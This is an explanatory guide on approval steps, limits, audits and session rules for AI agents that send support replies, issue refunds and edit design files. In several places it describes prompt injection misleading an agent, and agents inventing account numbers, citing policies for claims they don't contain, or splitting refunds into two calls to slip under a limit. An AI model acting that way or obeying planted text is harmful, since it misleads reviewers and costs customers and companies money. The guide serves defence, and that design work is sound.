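The design tool has the same problem. Suppose the agent prepares the shorter lamp card at 10:50, and the copywriter adds "Bulb not included" to the original at 10:55. At 11:00, the designer approves the shorter card from a comparison made before that edit. The tool should compare the original card with its stored version, refuse to replace it, and make a new comparison that includes the added line. Zendesk introduced a similar check in January 2026 for staff who update many tickets at once. It compares the time each ticket last changed with the time recorded at the start, skips any ticket that somebody has edited since, and updates the rest.

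The maker has to decide what counts as a relevant change. If any edit to the file cancelled an approval, a busy team could never replace anything. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, tying approval to the version of a whole ticket caused refusals when there was a change to a field the agent hadn't used. Checks limited to facts relevant to the action allowed all nine harmless cases that broader checks had refused. For the lamp card, the tool should watch the card and the shared components inside it, but not the rest of the page.

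Before the tool acts, the software has to confirm that the approval is still in force and that the version of the card or ticket is unchanged. The designer may click "Use this one" and then withdraw the approval, or a manager may cancel a refund, without changing the card or ticket.

It also has to check both in the same operation as the change. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents used LangChain's standard approval feature, and the facts or the approval changed before the approved calls ran. LangChain ran all 28 calls anyway, while an added check at the moment of execution refused all 28 in matching runs. A more careful model wouldn't have helped, because the model had no turn between the change and the action. An agent can also cause this problem by proposing two edits to one card. After the first edit, the comparison the designer approved for the second is out of date. The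 tool can combine such edits into one proposal and show the final card.

### Retries and silence

If the sending service delivers an approved reply but the connection fails before the console receives confirmation, the console tries again and the customer gets the same email twice. The same failure with issue_refund could refund her $120 instead of $60.

To prevent this, the console gives each approved call its own number, and the sending service keeps a list of the numbers it has handled. If a number arrives again, the service returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. Pan and Hou's system recognises duplicates by comparing selected inputs, for 24 hours by default. Holloran recommends using the call's own number, which is safer for refunds because a customer who bought two lamps may be owed two identical refunds. The service should keep each number for as long as anyone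 could replay the saved run, which may be more than a day.

Developers can cause an action to run twice by answering several approval requests at once. In LangChain's newer mode, if one answer in a group is invalid, the tools for the other requests may run even though those requests still appear to be pending. Answering them again runs the tools a second time. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an email went out, the service should prompt a person to check the mail log before it tries again.

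Approvals and unanswered requests both need an expiry time. A reply to a customer may be out of date within hours, while a proposed redesign might wait until the next day. When a request expires, the action should not run. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a proposed security system for agents, a timeout blocks the call just as a rejection does. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI similarly advises that the software should refuse if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

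Some products allow the opposite. According to Budibase's *Agent tools and permissions*, a company that builds agents on its platform can choose whether an unanswered request expires, counts as rejected or counts as approved. The default waiting time is one day. With the last option, a refund proposed on Friday evening could go out on Saturday evening without anyone having opened the request. A company might prefer this for minor changes that aren't worth holding up, such as correcting a tag. But the action is then a free action with a delay, and the maker should treat it as one. Nobody has consented to it, so it shouldn't count towards the number of actions that people approved.

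### Who may approve

A reviewer should be able to approve only what they could do themselves. Holloran gives the example of a support employee who approves a $5,000 refund that the company doesn't allow them to issue by hand. The console should check the reviewer's permissions when they click, and again just before the action runs, because they may have changed roles while the request was waiting.

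The person who asked for an action may be the wrong person to approve it. Workato's *User confirmation* distinguishes a user's confirmation that the agent understood the request from business approval by a manager or system owner. A designer can confirm that the agent changed the right button, but if the button is a shared component, its owner has to decide whether the other screens that use it should change too. Budibase lets a company require approval from one reviewer, a majority or all of them. For a reply to a customer, one named reviewer is usually best, since two may each assume that the other has read it closely.

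### What the reviewer sees

The worst review screens don't show what the reviewer is approving. When Budibase sends an approval request to a chat program such as Slack, the message names the requester and the tool but omits the tool's inputs unless the company selects fields to share. This caution is reasonable because anyone in the Slack channel can read those fields. So for customer replies, the notification should link to the full request in the console instead of offering an "Approve" button in the channel.

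Showing reviewers the exact inputs helps, but it isn't enough. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the inputs approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, down from 55%. They did better when the screen also included the user's original instruction and the task history. Workato advises makers to show readable values instead of internal codes, because agents sometimes fill in plausible but wrong values. For example, an agent might update the wrong ticket when a conversation mentions two. A representative can spot a wrong customer name more easily than a wrong eight-digit number.

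The agent's own explanation shouldn't replace any of this. If planted text has misled the agent, its explanation will sound convincing even though the action is wrong. Holloran recommends having the product's code describe the action's effect from the product's own data. A line such as "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" exposes a misplaced decimal point that "I'm processing the customer's refund" would hide. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, similarly concludes that reviewers need evidence they can use to challenge a claim without trusting another generated explanation.

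Emails and pictures need different approval screens. *AgentClick* (2026), a review tool for coding agents, shows an email as a complete message and a file change as marked differences, with the full file available. A poor approval request for send_reply might look like this:

> The agent wants to use send_reply on ticket 4182.
> Reason: The lamp arrived damaged and our policy supports a full refund.
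> Approve / Reject

The representative can't see the reply, the recipient or the policy. A better request would contain the following.

> To: Maria Lind, maria@example.com, the address on the order. No copies, no attachments.
>
> "Hello Maria, I'm sorry your lamp arrived cracked. We'll refund the full $60 to your card within five working days. You don't need to return the lamp."
>
> Promises a refund of $60. Order total: $60. Earlier refunds: none.
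> "Full refund": damage policy, paragraph 2 (open).
> "Five working days": no source found.
> "You don't need to return the lamp": damage policy, paragraph 4 (open).
>
> Her latest message, 10:02: "It was cracked when I opened the box." (Open the full ticket.)
> Nobody can recall this email once it has gone.
>
> Send this reply / Edit / Don't send

The representative can start by checking any claim marked "no source found". The console should open each source from the company's own files, since a model can cite a real policy for a claim the policy doesn't contain. The button is labeled with its action, "Send", so that even a representative in a hurry can see what clicking it will do.

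For replace_selection, a poor request might be this.

> Replace 1 element on "Product cards"?
> The new version is cleaner and easier to scan.
> Yes / No

A good one needs pictures, and some text for the things that pictures don't reveal.

> Left: the current lamp card, in its row on the page. Right: the same row with the new card, at the same size.
>
> Text: 41 words removed, shown crossed out in the full description. They include "Bulb not included", which the copywriter added today at 10:55.
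> Picture: moved to the left. Price: unchanged.
> Button: still linked to the shared component.
> Comments: the legal team's question stays attached to the price.
>
> One undo restores the old card and keeps colleagues' later edits. It won't change copies that somebody has already exported.
>
> Use the new card / Edit / Keep the current card

The software should check whether the button is still linked and show the result on the screen, because the pictures can't show this. It should also show what it can't determine, such as whether anyone has exported the card.

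Reviewers using a screen like this can still miss harm that builds up over several steps. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whose danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, with either the plain log or the screen that stated the consequence. In a separate test, the software that wrote those statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in ten would have reached a reviewer without a correct description. A support console can reduce one such risk by marking any passage in a reply that the agent copied from an internal note, even if the passage went through two drafts first.

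### Tests and logs

The maker should test the approval step with a customer account whose inbox they control and a design file they can afford to lose.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Reject a reply | The inbox stays empty, and the agent receives the reason |
| Change one word, then approve | The edited text arrives, once |
| Write again as the customer before the reply goes out | The console holds the reply and shows the new message |
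| Edit the original card after the preview | The card stays, and the designer gets a new comparison |
| Remove the reviewer's rights after they approve | Nothing runs |
| Cut the connection just after sending, then retry | The customer has one email |
| Let a request expire | Nothing runs |
| Write "the manager has already approved this" in a ticket | The console still asks |

The maker needs to repeat the first test if the rule depends on a call's inputs. LangChain checks such a rule again when the run resumes. If the rule no longer requires approval, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. The maker also has to run the tests in the product that people will use. Workato's test mode, for example, doesn't reproduce the confirmation step, so Workato tells developers to test that step in a real conversation, from an account that didn't build the agent.

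Every test should leave a log entry with the reviewer's name, the time, the decision, the exact content they approved and what else was on their screen. Without a record of the screen, nobody can tell later whether the reviewer overlooked a warning or was never shown one. The result should go in a separate entry, because an approved reply can still fail to send. The console's code should write both entries, since the agent's own account may be wrong. If a request expired, or ran because of a setting, the entry should record the setting and leave the reviewer's name blank.

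## Relaxing or tightening the rule for particular calls

A rule that covers a whole tool treats a $4 refund for a late lamp the same as a $900 refund for a broken chandelier. After a few weeks of logged decisions, a company will want to stop requiring approval for calls that reviewers never refuse. It may also find calls that ran without approval but should have required it.

### Rules that depend on the inputs

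In OpenAI's toolkit, `needsApproval` can be `true` or a function of the call's inputs. A rule for refunds might look like this.

```typescript
const issueRefund = tool({
  name: "issue_refund",
  description: "Refund all or part of an order to the original card.",
  parameters: z.object({
    orderId: z.string(),
    cents: z.number().int().positive(),
  }),
  needsApproval: async (_context, { orderId, cents }) => {
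    const order = await orders.get(orderId);
    return cents > 5000 || order.refundedCents > 0;
  },
  execute: async (refund) => payRefund(refund),
});
```

The agent can now refund up to $50 without asking if that order has no earlier refunds. The code reads the amount from the call but looks up earlier refunds in the order database, because the model might leave them out or get them wrong.

Other inputs can decide the matter too. The limits in this table are only examples.

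| Input | Free | Approval | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund amount | Up to $50, if it is the order's first refund | Larger or repeated refunds | More than the customer paid |
| Recipient | A colleague | The customer on the ticket | Anyone else |
| Channel | An internal note | Email or private chat | A public page |
| Objects changed | Up to five, in a private draft | More than five, or any in a shared file | Every page at once |

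A function that returns only yes or no can't represent the last column. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, the guide to a toolkit for building agents in TypeScript, describes rules that can also refuse a call. In its payment example, the software refuses payments from anyone who isn't an administrator, asks for approval of payments above 1,000, and allows smaller ones without approval.

The product's code should itself determine facts such as who will receive a message and how many objects a call will change. An address inside the company may be a mailing list that includes clients, and a call that replaces one frame may also replace sixty objects inside it.

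A refund within the limit can still go to the wrong person. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, invents a different account number and transfers money there. *Sapien* (2026) gives another example, the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A good rule for that request makes the agent list the past week's transactions first, then lets it pay only a sender and an amount from that list. A similar rule in the support console would let the agent refund only an order it has read on the current ticket.

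### Limits on totals

AWS shows how an administrator can write a rule in plain words, such as allowing refunds of less than $500, and have software convert it to code. The code follows that wording and checks each refund separately, so twenty refunds of $499 would all pass and cost the company $9,980. Allowing refunds of up to $50 without approval leaves the same gap, since 200 refunds of $50 come to $10,000.

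This can happen without an attack on the agent. The agent may misread the returns policy and repeat the mistake on every ticket that day. Customers may notice that requests for $50 succeed immediately. An agent that can't refund $90 in one call may try two calls of $45, so the rule above also checks for earlier refunds on the order.

The company therefore also needs limits on the total refunded per customer and per day. With a daily limit of $500, the agent can lose at most $500 that day before further refunds need a person's approval. Refunds that a person has approved needn't count towards the limit, because it exists to cap unreviewed refunds. For messages, the number sent matters most, so the console might allow 20 replies an hour on one topic without approval. If the agent starts telling customers about a policy that doesn't exist, the twenty-first reply that hour goes to a representative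 for approval.

The console should keep its refund totals in the same database as the refunds, so that they cover all tickets. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up an agent's transfers over five minutes and refuses any that would bring the sum to 3,000, so the third transfer of 1,000 fails. But AWS keeps a separate total for each session and warns that each new session starts from zero. Most consoles would treat each ticket as a session, so an agent with 200 tickets would have 200 separate totals, and the $10,000 would go out even though every check worked as designed. AWS also limits the look-back to 24 hours, so a daily loss just under the limit could continue for months.

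Two refunds proposed at the same moment can still exceed a limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits. Two agents each ask to spend one more, both requests pass the check, and the team ends up at 11. Similarly, if the agent in the console has refunded $460 of its $500 limit and proposes $40 on each of two tickets, each refund fits, but together they bring the total to $540.

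The remedy is to check the total and claim the money in one database operation.

```sql
UPDATE refund_allowance
SET spent_cents = spent_cents + :cents
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND spent_cents + :cents <= 50000;
```

If this changes a row, `payRefund` can go ahead, and the code should add the amount back to the allowance if the payment then fails. If no row changes, the allowance is used up and the console asks a person to approve the refund.

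If the company also has an overall refund budget, other refunds may use it up while one waits for a manager's approval. Peng and Wu propose either reserving the money while the request waits or checking the budget again when the manager decides. Reserving the money can hold up other customers' refunds, while checking again can waste the manager's effort if the budget has run out. For small refunds that managers decide within the hour, a second check is simpler.

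### When the session makes a free action risky

Some calls need a stricter rule because of what the agent has already read. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text an outsider could have written, and a way to send information out. Prompt injection could cause an agent with all three to put private data into an outgoing message.

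Because the risk depends on everything the agent can do in a session, Model Context Protocol's blog suggests treating the session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted text, and tightening approvals from then on. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a similar rule. Until prompt injection can be reliably detected, an agent may have any two of the three capabilities without supervision, but with all three it needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's version of the third capability also includes changing data, so it covers refunds as well as messages.

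Tracking the outsider's text and asking for approval only when some of it appears in a message would be less disruptive. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why that is hard. Agents paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so the original words disappear. The text can also influence which tool the agent chooses next without any of it appearing in the call. A single switch for the whole session is less precise but harder to get around.

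In the design tool, the switch would rarely interrupt work. If a company has agreed in advance that the agent may send selections to another company's model for summaries, that permission can apply while the agent works on the team's own cards and end when it opens a brief that a client uploaded. A new session with a clean context can start with the switch off, but if the agent saved a note based on the brief, any later session that reads the note should start with the switch on.

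The support console is a harder case because every ticket begins with text that anyone could have written. The agent needs the customer's record to answer it, and the answer goes outside the company. The switch would therefore be on from the first step, and every reply would need approval.

Approval is also a weak defence here. In the study by Li and colleagues, only 15% of participants noticed the attack on the email task, even with an alert. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly, and Willison is just as sceptical of filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks. A company that wants to send some replies without approval does better to remove one of the three capabilities.

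For order-status replies, the console can do this with a narrow tool, send_order_status, which takes only a ticket number. The console's code checks that the customer is the account holder, fetches the order, fills in a fixed text and sends it to the address on the order. The model decides only whether to call the tool. An outsider who misled the agent could at most make it send a customer the true status of their own order. The agent can still use the tool at the wrong moment, for instance when the customer has asked for a refund, so somebody has to measure how often that happens before the tool runs without approval.

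### Standing approvals

A representative who adds the tag "late delivery" thirty times a day would like to approve it only once. Many products offer a button for this, usually labeled "Always allow" or "Don't ask again". If each request takes 16 seconds, clicking that button would save eight minutes a day.

AWS calls such grants useful for routine work, but observes that people then exercise their judgement when they give the grant rather than when the agent acts. The representative looks at one tag on one ticket and, by clicking, decides about hundreds of future tickets.

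Such grants also tend to be too broad. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow every command beginning with a word such as "python", which is nearly as permissive. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic's engineers think many people write these rules for convenience while approving commands by hand. A narrow rule won't match a command that differs slightly, so users have a reason to write a broad one.

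Makers can cause the same problem through the design of an "Always allow" button. Under a proposed reply, the button could permit sending this text to this customer, any reply on this ticket, or any reply to anyone. The broadest permission is often the easiest to build. In OpenAI's toolkit, the `alwaysApprove` option covers every later call to the same tool until the run ends, whatever the inputs. Limiting the permission to one run helps, but the toolkit saves it with a paused run, so it can last for days.

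AWS advises limiting each grant to a specific command, input pattern or resource, and never issuing one for all calls of a type. For high-risk actions, it recommends either issuing no grants or having people renew them at set intervals. The grants below apply this advice to the example products.

| Too broad | Better |
|---|---|
| Always add tags | Always add the tag "late delivery" |
| Always send replies | Always use send_order_status for verified customers |
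| Always replace selections | Replace selections on this page until I close the file, while nobody else has it open |
| Always issue refunds | No standing approval, only the limits set by the company |

The screen for granting permission can make up for some of the lost judgement by showing which past calls the grant would have covered. For example, a representative about to allow a tag might see that the rule would have matched 412 calls last month, including three that colleagues rejected, and could then review those three. The console should also list every active grant with its owner, its expiry date and a button to withdraw it.

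A standing approval should never override a block. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches. A command the user has allowed therefore still won't run if the company has denied it. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code also sets aside the broadest "allow" rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the automated reviewer. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. A support console that adds an automated reviewer should likewise set aside the broadest approvals its representatives have already granted and keep the narrow ones.

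### When nobody can answer

Agenta, a platform for building agents, says in *Permissions* that an approval takes a second in a chat but stalls a run that starts at six in the morning with nobody there. It advises deciding beforehand what such an agent may and must not do. The software can hold a call until someone arrives, refuse it, or run it under a permission somebody gave in advance.

Holding suits actions that will still make sense later, such as a refund or a considered reply. Each ticket should be a separate run, so that one refund held at two in the morning doesn't stop work on all the others. If the representative finds 120 held replies at nine o'clock, reading them at 33 seconds each will take 66 minutes, and the last ones will probably get less attention than the first. The console can therefore list the requests with the largest possible loss first.

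Refusal is better when the action is optional or would be out of date by morning. The agent learns at once that it can't take the action, and can finish the job another way. For example, an agent translating forty product cards overnight might ask to replace the originals. If the tool refuses, the agent can put the translations beside them as copies, and the designer can choose among finished cards the next day.

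Permission in advance should cover only a short list of actions. Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation* describes a setting that lets agents write to other systems without asking when they run on a schedule or in response to an event. If a user is present, the agent still asks. That distinction is sensible, but the setting applies to a whole group of actions. Glean advises administrators to first switch off destructive actions, such as deleting or closing, or to make a separate group with only the actions they want.

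A new Slack message is one of Glean's examples of an event that can start such a run. If outsiders can post in the channel, their text starts an agent that may write to company systems with nobody watching and may also have private data. Meta admits that its rule fits background work badly because a human check there is disruptive or doesn't work. For now, an unattended agent that reads outsiders' text should have only narrow tools such as send_order_status.

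A session can also become unattended partway through. AWS's post describes a hypothetical agent that trades for a bank's clients. If its adviser hasn't interacted with it for 15 minutes, the agent can no longer trade but can still look up prices. Similarly, a design tool could let the agent work only on copies while the designer is away.

Rules of this kind are easy to reverse by mistake. In AWS's post, the sample code for the 15-minute rule permits trades *unless* the adviser has interacted recently, the opposite of what the text describes. The mistake would have shown up within an hour in the log-only mode that AWS's *Temporal policies* describes, which records the decisions a new rule would have produced without enforcing them.

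### Freeing a class of calls

Suppose the console sends representatives 200 order-status replies a day for approval, and they approve nearly all of them. At 45 seconds each, the reviews take two and a half hours a day. The company can take the following steps to find out whether the console can stop asking for approval on these replies.

1. Define the class so that code can recognise it. "Every send_order_status call for a customer with one open order" will do, but "simple questions" won't.
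2. Log every approval, edit and rejection, with a reason for each rejection.
3. Choose the highest acceptable error rate before looking at any results.
4. Have someone check a random sample of the calls without knowing what the representative decided.
5. If the sample meets the target, free a small share of the calls and keep checking.
6. Restore approval as soon as the errors pass a number fixed in advance.

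An administrator considering which actions to pre-approve may already have some useful data. Zendesk's new page for auto assist, which is in early access, shows how often representatives approved suggestions over the past seven days and the percentage of tickets on which the AI made one. It also breaks down the acceptance rate by type of source, such as procedures or help articles. A low rate is a clear sign to wait, but a high rate is much harder to interpret.

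If representatives rejected 2 of the last 400 order-status replies, the rejection rate is 0.5%, but the log contains only the errors that somebody caught. If *r* is the share of replies rejected and *k* is the share of errors caught, the true error rate is about *r* / *k*. If representatives caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the true rate would be 0.5% / 0.136, or about 3.7%. About 15 of the 400 replies would have been wrong, and 13 of those would have reached customers. The same log would also be consistent with a true rate of 1% if representatives caught half the errors.

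Rejections can mislead in the other direction, because people also reject replies that are fine. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) classified 9,370 rejections made by support staff at T-Tech, using samples that annotators had read. They estimate that 37.2% of the rejected suggestions were acceptable. For example, staff had wanted a softer tone or had made an optional check first.

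Edits are more informative if the log separates changes to facts from changes to wording. In a teaching example, Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, suggests letting a bot answer customers directly only when staff's final replies differ little from its drafts in every ticket category. For reply types that the agent writes freely, the console could compare dates, amounts and order numbers before and after each edit, to distinguish caught errors, such as a wrong delivery date, from changes of style, such as an added "Kind regards".

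### How many calls to audit

An audit avoids the problem of the unknown catch rate because the auditor looks for errors in calls that representatives approved as well as those they refused. The auditor needs time, the order record and the customer's question, and shouldn't see the representative's decision. The sample has to be random, because if staff choose which replies to send to the auditor, they will choose the ones that already look odd.

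If an audit of *n* random calls finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because the chance that all *n* calls are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true error rate, and setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. For 300 calls with no errors, the bound is about 1%. One error among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% would take about 475 calls in total with only that one error.

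The bound also shows which actions a company might be able to exempt from human approval this way. The table uses the 37.5-cent review cost and 50% catch rate from the earlier reply example. The $10 loss for a wrong order-status reply is invented.

| Action | Loss from an error | Approval stops paying below | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-status reply | $10 | 7.5% | 40 |
| Average reply | $60 | 1.25% | 240 |
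| Action with a severe loss | $6,000 | 0.0125% | 24,000 |

Nobody will audit 24,000 calls by hand, so severe actions should stay behind approval or a hard limit however good their record looks. Forty audits are too few to rely on, even for order-status replies. They might all come from one quiet day before the warehouse changed its delivery partner. The bound applies only to the calls that the sample was drawn from, and it is calculated as if errors were independent, though they often come in groups. Sampling 300 calls over several weeks partly addresses these problems.

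Auditors miss errors too. If they find nine in ten, 300 clean calls support an error rate below 1.1% instead of 1%, which hardly matters. If they do no better than Anthropic's testers, the same calls support only a rate below about 7%. A company can test its auditors by planting a few replies with known mistakes.

### Releasing gradually and going back

The company can begin by letting a tenth of the order-status replies run without approval. At 200 replies a day, that is 20, few enough to audit them all after they go out, and 15 days would give 300 audited calls. Some products have a control for this. Ada's *Launch controls* describes a setting in its customer-service software for the percentage of inquiries that the AI agent answers, with the rest going to staff. Salesforce's own support team planned a four-week rollout with limited exposure and a lot of monitoring. At 20 audits every weekday,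 a rollout of that length would produce 400 audited calls.

If the results hold, the company can stop requiring approval for half the replies, and then for all of them. After that, the approval log will be empty and the audit will be the main source of information, so it has to continue. At three minutes each, 20 audits a day take an hour, so the company still saves an hour and a half.

The company might restore human approval when a week's 100 audits find three or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, this happens by chance in about 8% of weeks and leads to some needless approvals. If the rate has risen to 5%, there is an 88% chance that the first week's audits find enough errors to restore approval. The company should also restore approval immediately after a single severe error, such as sending one customer's order details to another, or when there is a new model, a new reply text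 or a change in the order system. It has to keep enough staff to do this, since approval adds two and a half hours of reviewing a day.

T-Tech took a similar approach and published its results. It first logged how its support staff worked, then trained a model to suggest each next step. Staff accepted or corrected the important steps. They accepted 92% of transfers to a colleague and 87% of clicks on buttons and other controls, but only 51% of messages to customers. T-Tech then trained another model on those decisions to judge which steps could run without a person. Staff still had to approve closing each conversation at first, but T-Tech later dropped that check where the results allowed it.

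In a week-long comparison with about 15,500 customers in each group, staff spent 139 seconds per customer with AI, compared with 227 without it, and 45% of sessions with AI needed no staff. In a separate test, removing the last approval cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds, a 20% reduction, although the paper reports 25%.

In the company's independent quality audit, trained evaluators blindly scored 400 random chats a day from each group on the same 100-point scale it uses for employees. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups. This is better evidence than an acceptance rate, but a day's sample of 400 measures the average only to within about three points, and a rare, serious error would barely change that average.

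T-Tech decides separately for each topic whether to automate it. When a topic shows warning signs, such as more corrections by staff or lower customer satisfaction, the software stops automating it and staff go back to approving its important steps. The company retrains the models on the new decisions and tests them again before the next release. Topics with too few examples continue to need staff approval.

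The paper contradicts itself on whether messages to customers need approval, which is the most important question for a support console. In its description of the final stage, the system runs important steps by itself, including sending messages to customers, but under its ethical statement, sending a message always requires a person's explicit approval. The savings are good evidence for dropping approval of routine clicks and transfers, but a company that wants to drop it for replies will have to rely on its own audit.
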